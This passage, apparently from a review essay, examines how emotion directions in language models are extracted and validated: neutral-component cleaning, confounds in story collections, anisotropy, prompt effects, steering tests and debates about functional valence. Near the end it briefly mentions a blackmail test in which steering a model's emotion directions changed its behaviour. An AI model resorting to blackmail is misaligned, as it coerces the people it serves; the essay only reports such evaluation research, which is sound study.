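The procedure made a much larger difference in the two small Qwen models studied in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* The paper used 12,810 neutral comments from the same collection as its emotional ones. At the selected layers, the first component held 99.74% of the neutral variance in the 0.5B model and 99.12% in the 3B model. The 50% rule therefore removed only that component, as any threshold between 30% and 70% would have.

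| | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, cleaned | 3B, raw | 3B, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for emotions, average over layers | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine with sentiment direction, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 0.232 | 0.551 |
| Cosine with sentiment direction, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Accuracy of sentiment probe, film reviews | 81.88% | 81.77% | 79.13% | 78.21% |
| Accuracy of sentiment probe, tweets | 88.66% | 87.99% | 90.70% | 90.09% |

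The AUROC comes from scoring 879 held-out comments along each emotion direction. The cosines are between a valence direction and a sentiment direction. The valence direction is the average of the four pleasant emotion directions minus the average of the four unpleasant ones. The sentiment direction is the average activation on positive texts minus the average on negative ones.

Before cleaning, the valence direction in the smaller model was almost perpendicular to the sentiment direction. Cleaning raised the cosine between them about 15-fold on film reviews and 9-fold on tweets. If the sentiment direction has no part along the removed component, cleaning can raise the cosine only by shortening the valence direction, so the raw direction would have been about 15 times as long as the cleaned one according to the film reviews, and 9 times according to the tweets. These estimates should match,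 so the assumption can't be exactly right, but both suggest that roughly 99% of the raw direction's squared length was unrelated to sentiment.

The researchers don't say what the dominant component represents, but it may reflect text length. In many language models, the first token of a text has an unusually large activation, and this study averaged over all tokens of each comment. If the first token contributes 1,000 units along some direction, it adds 100 to the average for a ten-token comment and 50 for a twenty-token comment. The directions for emotions that people express in shorter comments would then partly represent short length. Correlating the component with one divided by the number of tokens would test this. Anthropic's recipe avoids this problem by starting the average at the 50th token.

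Sentiment probes were slightly less accurate after the cleaning in all four comparisons. They probably didn't benefit because they were trained on eight emotion scores at once. If the same unwanted component affects all eight scores, training can find weights that cancel it, which isn't possible with a single direction used without training. Although the raw valence direction was poorly aligned with the film-review sentiment direction, the seven-dimensional emotion subspace contained about as much of the sentiment direction before cleaning as after (49.5% and 50.2% of that direction's squared length in the smaller model).

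The raw valence direction was also less effective for steering than the cleaned one. The researchers added each direction at 5% of the activation's norm and measured the change in the model's preference for "positive" over "negative". For film reviews and the smaller model, the change was 0.10 with the raw direction, 0.80 with the cleaned one, and 0.22 with the strongest of 50 random directions. The raw direction also had less effect than the strongest random one for the other model and for tweets, while the cleaned direction always had more. Anyone who tested only the raw direction could have concluded that valence had no special influence on these models.

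### Can the cleaning delete emotion?

Texts without overt emotion can still be more or less pleasant. Routine conversations about a broken boiler and about a garden are both neutral, but they differ in valence. If such differences make up part of a leading component, removing that component also removes some valence. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the removed component loses a quarter of its squared length.

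*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* warns of this risk. Ablating the cleaned emotion subspace reduced Qwen's accuracy less than ablating the raw one in all four combinations of model and dataset. This would happen if the cleaning had deleted something the model uses for sentiment, or if the removed component affected accuracy for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

Cleaning had mixed effects in Hollowell's results. In Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18% of the variance of the emotion directions and slightly improved their match with human ratings, from 0.681 to 0.720 for valence and from 0.619 to 0.668 for arousal. For directions built from the embedding table alone, cleaning raised the correlation with valence from between 0.03 and 0.07 to about 0.5 in the 2B and 9B models, but lowered the correlation with arousal from between 0.19 and 0.33 to below 0.2 in all six models.

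The cleaning may have removed real information about arousal, or something that only accompanies arousal, such as shorter sentences in agitated stories. It is also possible that no information was lost, since cleaning can move arousal partly onto the third principal component of the 171 directions, and Hollowell compares arousal ratings with the second.

Researchers could test this more directly by using UUᵀv, the part that cleaning normally discards, to score Keeman's emotional vignettes and their matched neutral versions. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that cleaning removed only unrelated variation. A clearly higher value would mean that it also removed something that distinguishes emotional from neutral texts when topic and length are the same.

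### The same models with different stories

Researchers can test how much of a result comes from the stories by keeping the same model and changing the story collection. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* with two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of Anthropic's 171 emotions, then read both its own collection and the other model's. At every layer, the researchers computed the principal components of the emotion directions and correlated the first with human valence ratings and the second with arousal ratings. The table shows the best correlation at any layer.

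| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appears with either collection of stories. Arousal depends mainly on which model wrote them. Even Apertus gives a better match with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the difference can't come from each model processing its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and describe more bodily signs of arousal, but they did not analyze the text.

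The lower arousal correlations may be due to chance. With 171 emotions, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 1/√171 ≈ 0.08, so the highest value among several dozen layers could reach 0.17 by chance. The small number of stories also adds noise. If a property has standard deviation σ across stories, its average over n independent stories has a standard error of about σ/√n. This is 0.33σ for nine stories and 0.03σ for Anthropic's 1,200, so chance differences in setting or length are about eleven times as large with nine stories. The neutral collection had only 40 texts, so it gives a rough estimate of what to remove.

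The list of emotions also affects the result. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that in three other models, valence lined up with the first component, at a correlation of up to 0.89, but arousal was spread over several later ones. Hollowell attributes the difference from Gemma 2 27B to the number of emotions. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions instead of 171, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. A low correlation with the second component therefore doesn't mean the model lacks information about arousal, which may lie along other components. This could also explain part of the difference between the Apertus and Gemma stories.

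The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of stories. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the correlation with arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Two-thirds of the model's 26 layers is 17.33, so Hollowell's result depended on whether that number was rounded down or up. At layer 17, arousal seemed to become clearer as the base models grew from 2B to 27B, but at layer 18 there was almost no increase. In Gemma 4 E4B with Apertus's stories, reading only at two-thirds depth would have missed most of the correlation with valence, which peaked in the first half of the model, fell to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers.

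### High agreement with one procedure, almost none with another

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied the same procedure to twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was given the same third-person passages about 21 emotion categories, one of them neutral. Jeong took the activation at the last token, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 21. Directions from different models can't be compared number by number, because their activations have different dimensions. Jeong therefore computed the cosine between every pair of emotion directions within each model, which gives 210 values, and used a rank correlation to measure how similarly two models order those pairs.

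Instruction-tuned models from five families (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) had closely matching patterns of similarity between emotions, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. But all the models processed the same passages, so any confound in those passages could contribute to the match. If the passages for "sad" and "gloomy" share settings or words, every model will place the two emotions close together.

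Jeong then extracted directions while two of the models wrote their own stories. Two versions of this procedure gave correlations of 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. The versions differed in eight settings: the number of prompts, the number of samples, how the model picks each word, the maximum length, the token to read, the layer to read, the chat format, and whether to subtract the mean over emotions or the mean of neutral stories. Because all eight changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

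The last setting alone changes what a direction contains. Subtracting neutral stories instead of the mean over emotions adds the same vector to every emotion direction:

μ(e) − μ(neutral) = [μ(e) − μ(all)] + [μ(all) − μ(neutral)]

The second bracket contains whatever emotional stories share that neutral ones lack, which may include drama and vivid detail as well as emotion.

Numerical precision seemed to matter too. Jeong compared models stored in 16 bits with versions compressed to 8 bits, keeping other settings the same. The correlations between the two versions were 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Ordinary rounding is unlikely to explain this, since Hollowell found that 16-bit and 32-bit calculations on fixed texts in Gemma 2 27B gave directions with a cosine similarity above 0.999. But when a model writes its own stories, a tiny numerical change can alter one word and then everything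 after it. Jeong's comparison may therefore reflect differences in the stories as well as in how the models processed them.

Noise could explain much of the disagreement. In the precision test, the model wrote ten stories from each of five templates per emotion, always picking the most probable next word. Unless something else in the prompts varied, each template should have produced the same story ten times, leaving five distinct stories per direction instead of 50. Noise is also consistent with an odd result in Mistral, where changing both the method and the precision gave a higher correlation (0.41) than changing only the method (0.09).

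Jeong's paper also gives conflicting precisions for one of the two conditions in the comparison of settings, 8-bit in the text and 16-bit in a figure caption. The text can't be right, because it says this condition is the same as the 8-bit condition in the precision test, but the two gave different correlations.

Repeating the extraction with identical settings and new stories would show the highest agreement to expect. For Gemma 2, Hollowell estimated this by resampling the 1,200 stories per emotion. Two resampled similarity tables from the same model nearly always had an agreement score of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. Without such a figure for Jeong's procedure, correlations near zero show that the results aren't reproducible, but not that the settings changed how the model represents emotions.

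### When all activations point almost the same way

In some models, activations for unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Jeong measured it as the average cosine between activations for 20 short neutral sentences. The average ranged from 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Mistral to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B.

To see the effect on similarity scores, write each activation as h = m + e, where m is the same for all texts and e is specific to one text, perpendicular to m and always of the same length. The cosine between two activations is then

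cos(h₁, h₂) = (‖m‖² + e₁ · e₂) / (‖m‖² + ‖e‖²)

If unrelated texts have an average cosine of 0.997, two texts with the same e have a cosine of 1, and two with opposite e have a cosine of 0.994. All cosines therefore fall within a range of 0.006. If the average is 0.49, they can range from −0.02 to 1. A difference of 0.02 between two cosines could therefore be trivial in one model and impossibly large in another. Keeman's finding that, in most models, texts with the same emotion were barely more similar than other texts is hard to interpret without knowing the average cosine between unrelated texts in each model.

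Subtracting the mean removes m from the emotion directions only if m is equally large in every text. Suppose that h = s·m + e, where s varies a little between texts. The direction for an emotion then contains (s̄ₑ − s̄)m, where s̄ₑ is the average of s for that emotion and s̄ is the overall average. At an anisotropy of 0.997, m is about 18 times as long as e, so a 5% difference in s produces a vector about as long as e. The emotion directions then point mostly along m or against it, and their cosines move toward 1 or −1 regardless of what the emotions have in common.

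This would explain why the base Gemma 3 matched no other model in Jeong's study. Its correlations with the other eleven models were between 0.17 and 0.25, including just 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. Its cosines between emotions were also more spread out than any other model's. Jeong attributes the low correlations to noise, recommends reporting anisotropy next to every similarity score, and treats values above 0.95 as a warning. But Jeong also describes this model's representation of emotion as immature, which doesn't follow if the measurement is unreliable.

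Rescaling the similarity scores can't correct them. Jeong first tried subtracting a constant from each model's table and dividing by its spread. This changes the values but not their order, so the rank correlation between two models stays the same. A correction has to change the activations or directions before the cosines are computed. Neutral-component removal does this, and in the Qwen models it raised the cosine between valence and sentiment considerably. Jeong mentions a similar correction but did not test whether it reveals more structure in Gemma 3.

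### The prompt around the text

A direction or probe can also pick up the instructions that surround a text. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to distinguish six emotions. They presented the same texts without an instruction, with an instruction to identify the emotion, with a longer version of that instruction, and with the instruction plus examples. For tweets and Llama 3.1 8B, which has layers 0 to 31, the probes reached these accuracies:

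| Prompt | Layer 3 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 57% | 57% | 54% |
| Instruction | 57% | 81% | 79% |
| Longer instruction | 56% | 58% | 56% |
| Instruction and examples | 56% | 78% | 75% |

Without an instruction, accuracy peaked by layer 3 and later declined slightly. With the short instruction, it kept rising until layer 25. Which layers represent emotion therefore depends on the prompt, and Maheswaran and Desarkar suggest this is why earlier studies disagreed. As in the patching experiments, high accuracy in late layers may also reflect the answer the model is about to give.

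The longer instruction had the same purpose as the short one and almost the same length as the prompt with examples. Maheswaran and Desarkar added it to check whether the examples helped only by making the prompt longer, and found that length didn't explain the benefit. The longer instruction also lost nearly all of the short one's gain, which shows how fragile an instruction's effect is.

Using the same prompt for both sets of texts should remove its influence, because a constant cancels in the subtraction. Maheswaran and Desarkar built directions from such pairs and still found that the prompt strongly affected their accuracy in early layers. The simple model at the start leaves out a term that allows for this:

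h(text, prompt) = f(text) + g(prompt) + i(text, prompt)

Subtraction removes g but not i, the prompt's effect on how the model processes a particular text. For example, an instruction to look for emotion may make the model process emotional words differently, and that difference stays in the direction.

The results were more reassuring in later layers, where directions built from texts that a language model had written to evoke emotions worked on tweets, dialogues and crowdsourced accounts about as well as directions built from those collections. For anger in the crowdsourced accounts, both kinds of direction ranked the correct text higher in 91% of pairs at their best layer in Llama. A quirk of one collection is unlikely to explain this transfer, though shared vocabulary could.

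### Rewriting the same text

Rewriting a text gives tighter control than comparing separate collections of texts, because both versions have the same content. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) used a trained model to rewrite 900 math and science problems in six emotional tones, and filters to check that the content was preserved. One problem asks how far Elvis is from home after driving west for five hours and east for eight. In the disgust version, the hours are "disgusting" and "revolting", but the numbers are the same.

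Rewriting leaves traces of its own, so Dokme and colleagues added two controls. In one, the same model turned each emotional version back into neutral language without seeing the original. In the other, a different model paraphrased the original at about the length of the emotional versions but without emotion. If the effects add up, then

emotional − original ≈ emotion + rewriting

neutralized − original ≈ rewriting

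and the emotional version minus the neutralized one leaves mostly emotion. That last difference would also be a good way to build an emotion direction, because the same model wrote both texts.

In four open models, Dokme and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over all tokens and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from the original problem. Emotional versions were three to four times as far away as neutralized ones, and paraphrases were closer still. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle:

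1 − cos θ ≈ θ²/2

The activation therefore turned only about 1.7 to 2 times as far for the emotional versions. Dokme and colleagues may have widened the gap a little by how they selected the texts. They had several acceptable emotional versions of each problem and kept the one least similar to the original, though the candidates differed little by their measure.

They also trained a linear probe to sort activations into original, emotional, neutralized and paraphrased texts. It identified the emotional texts almost perfectly and most often confused neutralized texts with originals. It could also distinguish the paraphrases from the other texts, even though they contained no emotion. A probe trained on emotional rewrites and untouched originals could therefore score well by detecting that a text had been rewritten.

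These controls separate emotion from rewriting but not from emotional language, since words such as "disgusting" and "revolting" appear only in the emotional versions. Dokme and colleagues wrote three more sets that would help, one archaic, one bureaucratic, and one gross but free of emotion words, but they used them only to measure how often models solved the problems. The archaic and bureaucratic versions didn't lower accuracy, while the gross ones lowered it by about 3.5 points, so unpleasant content can affect a model without any emotion words. Measuring how far the gross versions shift the activations, and whether the shift is in the same direction as for the disgusted versions, would show how much of the effect on activations comes from naming the emotion.

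## Does the direction stand for one emotion or for something close to it?

A "fear" direction can come from carefully matched texts and still represent something other than fear. Frightening situations are usually unpleasant, agitating and dangerous, and they often involve wrongdoing. A direction that tracks any of these properties will give frightening texts a high score. Matching the texts more carefully can't fully solve this problem, because some of these properties are part of fear and others nearly always accompany it. Researchers also have to test whether one of these properties explains the scores better than fear does.

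### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. A new anxiety questionnaire should agree with other measures of anxiety, such as a clinician's rating (convergent validity), and agree less with measures of other things, such as depression (discriminant validity). If it correlates at 0.8 with ratings of both anxiety and depression, it may only measure general misery.

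Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both in one table of several traits, each measured by several methods. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists the rules for reading it. Measurements of the same trait by two methods should agree more than measurements of different traits do, whether those come from two methods or one. The comparison within one method is needed because a shared method can make unrelated traits look alike. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used such a table to analyze language models' answers to personality questionnaires. For emotion directions, the traits are emotions, and the methods could be different story collections or different speakers.

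The simplest version scores new texts of every emotion along every direction:

M(i, j) = v(i) · μ(j)

where v(i) is the direction for emotion i and μ(j) is the average activation on new texts with emotion j. These invented scores show what the "fear" row could look like:

| What the "fear" direction tracks | Fear texts | Anger texts | Sad texts | Joyful texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
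| Unpleasantness | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Excitement | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

Comparing fear with joy rules out excitement as what the direction stands for, since both emotions involve it, but doesn't rule out unpleasantness. Comparing fear with sadness rules out unpleasantness but not excitement, so both comparisons are needed.

A single AUROC for fear against everything else hides these differences. Suppose a collection has eight equally common emotions, four pleasant and four unpleasant. A direction that tracks only unpleasantness ranks a frightening text above all the pleasant ones and does no better than chance against the other three unpleasant emotions. Its AUROC for fear is

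(4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 7 ≈ 0.79

No other single scale can beat this figure on average over the eight emotions, even if the scale can be reversed for each emotion separately. When two emotions lie at the same end, any increase for one is matched by an equal decrease for the other.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* reports an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 for two small Qwen models after neutral-component removal. The limit above isn't exact for its test set, because the emotions there were not equally common, but the cleaned directions probably contain more than valence. The average doesn't show which emotions the directions still fail to separate.

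### Valence dominates, but the list of emotions matters

Valence is the most obvious alternative because it explains so much of the variation among emotion directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component of the 171 directions correlated with human valence ratings at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. Van der Ben and colleagues found similar correlations for valence in the open models they studied. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) used ratings by native speakers of several languages and also found valence easier to recover from activations than arousal.

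Arousal may be harder to find only because it is spread across several components. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* combined several components instead of relying on one, and the resulting directions correlated with the model's own ratings of emotion words at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Because the ratings came from the model, these correlations don't show that the directions match people's judgments.

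In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged activations over about 50 short passages for each of nine categories and used the first component, the direction along which the nine averages varied most, as a sentiment detector. In Llama 3 8B, this direction separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on thousands of labeled reviews. Radwan explains that the direction captures valence because valence "dominates emotion-text variance".

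The first component reflects valence partly because of the choice of categories. Four of the nine are pleasant, four are unpleasant and one is neutral, so the list contains a large contrast in valence. With only anger, fear, disgust and sadness, the first component would have to reflect mainly something else. The result also depends on the kind of data. When Radwan applied the same method to recordings of brain activity from people watching emotional videos, joy and fear fell on the same side of the first component. That pattern resembles arousal, and the component detected valence no better than chance.

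Radwan also removed the valence direction from three language models. Sentiment accuracy fell by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, compared with less than one point on average for random directions. But this was the accuracy of a probe trained on the original activations, not of the models' own answers. Such a probe can fail even if the sentiment information remains, because removal can shift every text to the same side of the probe's threshold. Such a shift could explain why accuracy fell to 50.5% in the model with the largest drop. Reporting the AUROC after removal would show whether the information was gone or the threshold was just in the wrong place.

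### How much do emotion and sentiment overlap?

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* measured the overlap directly. With d for the sentiment direction and Q for perpendicular directions of length one that span the emotion subspace, the share of the sentiment direction inside that subspace is

coverage = ‖QQᵀd‖² / ‖d‖²

This ranged from 40% to 67%. For a single direction, coverage is the squared cosine, so the published cosines also show how much of the overlap comes from valence alone. The table uses the cleaned directions.

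| Model and texts | Emotion subspace | Valence direction alone | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 50.2% | 35.9% | 0.8% |
| 3B, film reviews | 40.5% | 30.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 66.9% | 51.4% | 1.1% |
| 3B, tweets | 62.9% | 44.1% | 0.5% |

The valence direction alone accounts for 70% to 77% of the coverage.

Sentiment is a single direction, so it can fill at most one of the emotion subspace's seven dimensions, and a coverage of 67% doesn't mean that the emotion directions are two-thirds sentiment. The other six dimensions could distinguish anger from fear, or they could represent differences in topic and style. Random subspaces are also an easy baseline to beat, as they were for ablation. A seven-dimensional subspace built from comments about eight unrelated topics would show how much coverage to expect from any subspace built from real text.

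In steering, the emotion directions were hard to tell apart from the sentiment direction. For tweets, adding the cleaned valence direction at 5% of the activation's norm changed the preference for "positive" over "negative" by 0.39 in the smaller model and 1.21 in the larger. The sentiment direction changed it by 0.40 and 1.31, and the direction for joy alone by 0.37 and 1.07. The joy result is good convergent evidence, because a joy direction should make text more positive. But the task offers only two answers, so it can't distinguish joy from general positivity. The paper says its results do not establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

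### How much should they overlap?

Some overlap between emotion and valence is correct, since joy is pleasant. Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, measured how well emotion labels predict valence in 6,563 English, Arabic and Spanish tweets that people had annotated for both. Converted to AUROC, their test results are about 0.94 for joy, 0.82 for anger, 0.72 for fear and 0.54 for surprise, so a surprise label is almost no help in predicting whether a tweet is positive.

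These figures could be used to test emotion directions. The joy direction should overlap strongly with sentiment, the fear direction less, and the surprise direction hardly at all. If the surprise direction shifts sentiment as much as the joy direction does, it probably contains valence from the stories used to build it. This could happen if most of the surprises in those stories were birthday parties.

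Texts with mixed emotions would be even more informative, such as one by someone who is furious about a delay and thrilled to be home. These feelings may cancel out along a valence direction, while separate directions for anger and joy should both give high scores. When Öhman and Mohammad predicted the valence of clearly positive or negative tweets from their emotion labels, tweets with both positive and negative labels made up 9.0% of the set but 54.8% of the errors. The error rate was 33.6% for these tweets and 2.7% for the rest.

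The Qwen study built its directions only from comments with a single emotion label, which excluded comments labeled with several emotions. In the collection it used, when an annotator chose more than one emotion for a comment, 16.3% of those judgments combined a positive emotion with a negative one.

Researchers also need to separate valence from topic and vocabulary. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) wrote 100 sets of prompts in which the user reports good, bad or neutral news about the same thing. For example, the user has been accepted by a PhD program, been rejected, or received an email about it. Venkatesh measured how much the model favored next words such as "congratulations" over words such as "sorry" and "noted". In 69% to 85% of the sets, this score was higher for good news and lower for bad news than for the neutral version.

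Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but two independent guesses would both be right only 25% of the time. The observed rates are almost exactly what we would expect if success on good news and success on bad news were independent. In Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, the score moved the right way for 79% of good news and 88% of bad news, and 0.79 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70. The test makes it unlikely that the score only detects the topic, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the words "accepted" and "rejected". It also doesn't show whether the score measures pleasantness or only whether congratulations are appropriate.

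Venkatesh also used activation patching and found that the effect of bad news peaked early, at 14% to 27% of the model's depth, while the effect of good news peaked at 53% to 66%. This could mean that pleasantness and unpleasantness don't share one representation. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough to have an effect without much context. The difference could also come from defining the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score. Bad news should lower the score, so if "maximum" means the most positive change, the peak for bad news marks the layer where patching had the least effect.

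### Anger and excitement in a speech model

Two emotions can also look alike because both are intense. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* provides the kind of table that tests for this, using Moshi, the model that listens and speaks at the same time. Its directions are the average activation on recordings of an emotion minus the average on neutral recordings. The study steered Moshi while it spoke 720 neutral sentences. The words were fixed, so steering could only change how they sounded. A separate speech classifier then scored each clip for each emotion:

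| Steered toward | Angry | Happy | Sad | Surprised | Real speech with the intended emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.177 | **0.328** | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.717 |
| Happiness | 0.007 | **0.481** | 0.057 | 0.276 | 0.633 |
| Sadness | 0.008 | 0.037 | **0.650** | 0.015 | 0.448 |
| Surprise | 0.002 | **0.463** | 0.186 | 0.136 | 0.458 |

When steered toward anger, Moshi produced speech that the classifier scored only a quarter as high for "angry" as real angry speech, and nearly twice as high for "happy" as for "angry". Steering toward surprise had the same problem. Steering with four random directions of equal size left the happy score between 0.16 and 0.24, close to the 0.18 without steering, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't make Moshi sound happy.

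Part of the shortfall for anger comes from Moshi's limited ability to produce an angry voice. Real angry recordings scored only 0.315 for anger after passing through the model's output stage, and steering reached 56% of that. But this limitation made angry speech sound more neutral, so it can't explain why steering toward anger produced a happy voice.

A possible explanation is that some of the directions overlap. The study built each direction twice, once from each half of the speakers, with five speakers per half. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, while anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. For happiness, the figures were 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. The directions for anger and happiness therefore have reasonable convergent validity but almost no discriminant validity. Sadness was much easier to distinguish, since its cosine with itself was 0.58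 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion. It was also the emotion that steering produced most successfully.

Anger, happiness and surprise are all high in arousal, so they plausibly share a component of excitement. Subtracting neutral recordings leaves this component in each emotion's direction.

The study then removed half of the shared part, which raised the angry score from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowered the happy score from 0.33 to 0.16. Removing all of it reduced the angry score to 0.02. The shared part therefore isn't simply a confound, since an angry voice without excitement may not sound angry. An anger direction can overlap with happiness as long as it also contains enough of what distinguishes anger. For surprise, removing the shared part only made the results worse.

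All these scores come from one classifier, with no human listeners, and that classifier may tend to label Moshi's livelier speech as happy. A probe could still distinguish the three emotions in Moshi's activations fairly well, so the problem lies in the averaged directions rather than in missing information.

Directions in other models look more specific to one emotion, at least by easier tests. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model that describes images and measured which emotion words became more likely. Each direction mainly promoted words for its own emotion, with little overlap between anger, disgust and fear. A direction that encoded only an emotion's vocabulary would also pass this test, whereas the speech study held the words constant.

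How distinct directions appear also depends on the layer. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* reports the average cosine between 20 emotion directions in SmolLM2 1.7B. It was 0.96 a quarter of the way through the layers, 0.36 at the halfway point, 0.41 at three quarters and 0.93 at the end. For K directions of length one with an average cosine of c, the share of their squared length that they have in common is

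(1 + (K − 1)c) / K

The figure is 39% halfway through the model and 96% a quarter of the way through. Subtracting the mean of the 20 directions would bring their average cosine to about −0.05, so high cosines may reflect a shared component that is easy to remove. The lowest figure may also make the directions look more distinct than they are elsewhere in the model.

### Can moral badness be separated from unpleasantness?

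Cruelty is both immoral and unpleasant to read about, so a direction for moral badness may look much like one for negative emotion. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied whether models keep different kinds of value apart. They wrote 68 sentences in which the morality of an action varied independently of the number of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.8 on a scale from −10 to 10.

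The same confusion appeared in the activations. Scores along a morality direction and a grammar direction correlated at up to 0.75 in that model. In similar sentences that mentioned objects of different prices, reversing the part of the activation along the morality direction made the model's ratings of economic value more accurate. Their correlation with the actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

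The apparent effect of morality on grammar and economic ratings might be an effect of valence, because morality and valence were perfectly correlated in the original sentences (r = 1.00). In the first of two checks, Cho and colleagues replaced the moral and immoral actions with morally neutral experiences, such as stepping out into the first warm day after winter or finding a dead rat. Across 11 models, grammar ratings had an average correlation of 0.18 with valence, compared with 0.37 with morality. The results for economic ratings were less clear, since in Qwen2.5 7B they correlated more strongly with valence (0.85) than with morality (0.73).

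For the second check, Cho and colleagues used sentences in which morality and valence conflict. In one, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after a customer to return an overpayment. In another, the trader sells out by noon and keeps the overpayment. The correlation between morality and valence fell only to 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the economic set, so the two still shared 32% and 45% of their variance. After the researchers controlled for valence, Qwen's morality ratings correlated at 0.30 with its grammar ratings and at 0.46 with its economic ratings.

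Cho and colleagues conclude that moral value has an effect of its own. The second check supports this for Qwen2.5 7B, although another language model, not people, rated morality and valence. Both checks looked only at the models' ratings, so neither tested whether the morality direction differs from an unpleasantness direction. Scoring the traders' stories along both directions would be a first step toward testing that.

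Researchers could cross fear and danger in the same way:

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Afraid** | A hiker hears a bear outside her tent and trembles | A boy is sure there is a monster in his wardrobe |
| **Not afraid** | A laughing toddler crawls toward a cliff edge | A man whistles while he washes up |

A fear direction should give high scores to the top row, and a danger direction to the left column. The Tylenol prompt with the dangerous dose belongs in the bottom left, where there is danger without fear. Its high "terrified" score is therefore consistent with a danger direction, but the score may also reflect a prediction of how someone would feel on learning of the overdose. A similar design with calm but important events could test whether a direction stands for general emotional significance. Keeman thought the patches between rage and grief might carry this kind of significance.

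### Williams's alternatives to functional valence

A direction that passes all these tests may still not do what an emotion does. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether language models have functional valence, meaning internal states, conscious or not, that play the causal role of pleasure and displeasure. Williams reviews the study by Sofroniew and colleagues and two other studies.

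Williams accepts that all three found internal states with the right basic properties. They range from positive to negative, vary in degree, change from moment to moment and respond systematically to events. But several other kinds of state have these properties too:

| Alternative | What the state would represent | How it can differ from pleasure or displeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | What the model aims for | A person with an addiction can crave something and barely enjoy it |
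| Value judgement | How good or bad something is | Someone can judge one outcome worse than another without feeling worse |
| Belief about feelings | How someone feels | Someone can notice that a friend is upset without being upset |
| Role-play | How a character feels | An actor can portray pain without being in pain |
| Progress toward a goal | How well a task is going | A chess player can calmly notice that the game is going badly |

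Williams thinks "beliefs about feelings" is a good description of what the emotion directions in Claude represent. The model uses the same directions for the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, whereas a person's own pain differs from the thought that someone else is in pain. Williams adds that this overlap isn't decisive, because people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's.

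Valence should also motivate an agent to prolong pleasant states and end unpleasant ones. Sofroniew and colleagues did not steer along the valence component itself. In their blackmail test, steering toward "happy" had the same effect as steering toward "sad".

The findings of the other two studies have different rival explanations. Ren and colleagues had models choose which of two conversations had made them happier, and the models more often ended the kinds of conversation they ranked low. Williams points out that the models might simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the rankings and the decision to leave. Han and colleagues trained a model on a maze and found a direction that separated success from failure. Steering along it affected the model's confidence and its tendency to start over, which is consistent with the direction representing an estimate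 of progress. Its cosine similarity with the main valence component of the emotion directions was only 0.12, so the two share about 1% of their squared length.

Williams proposes tests that could distinguish between the rival explanations. Researchers could let a model press buttons that raise or lower its own activation along the valence direction, without telling it which button does what. If the direction works like pleasure, the model should come to prefer the button that raises the activation. Researchers could also steer the model toward different characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent. If its apparent enjoyment of abstract debate changes with the character, that supports the role-play explanation. Finally, they could steer the model along the valence direction and check whether it interprets ambiguous sentences more positively, as people in a good mood do.

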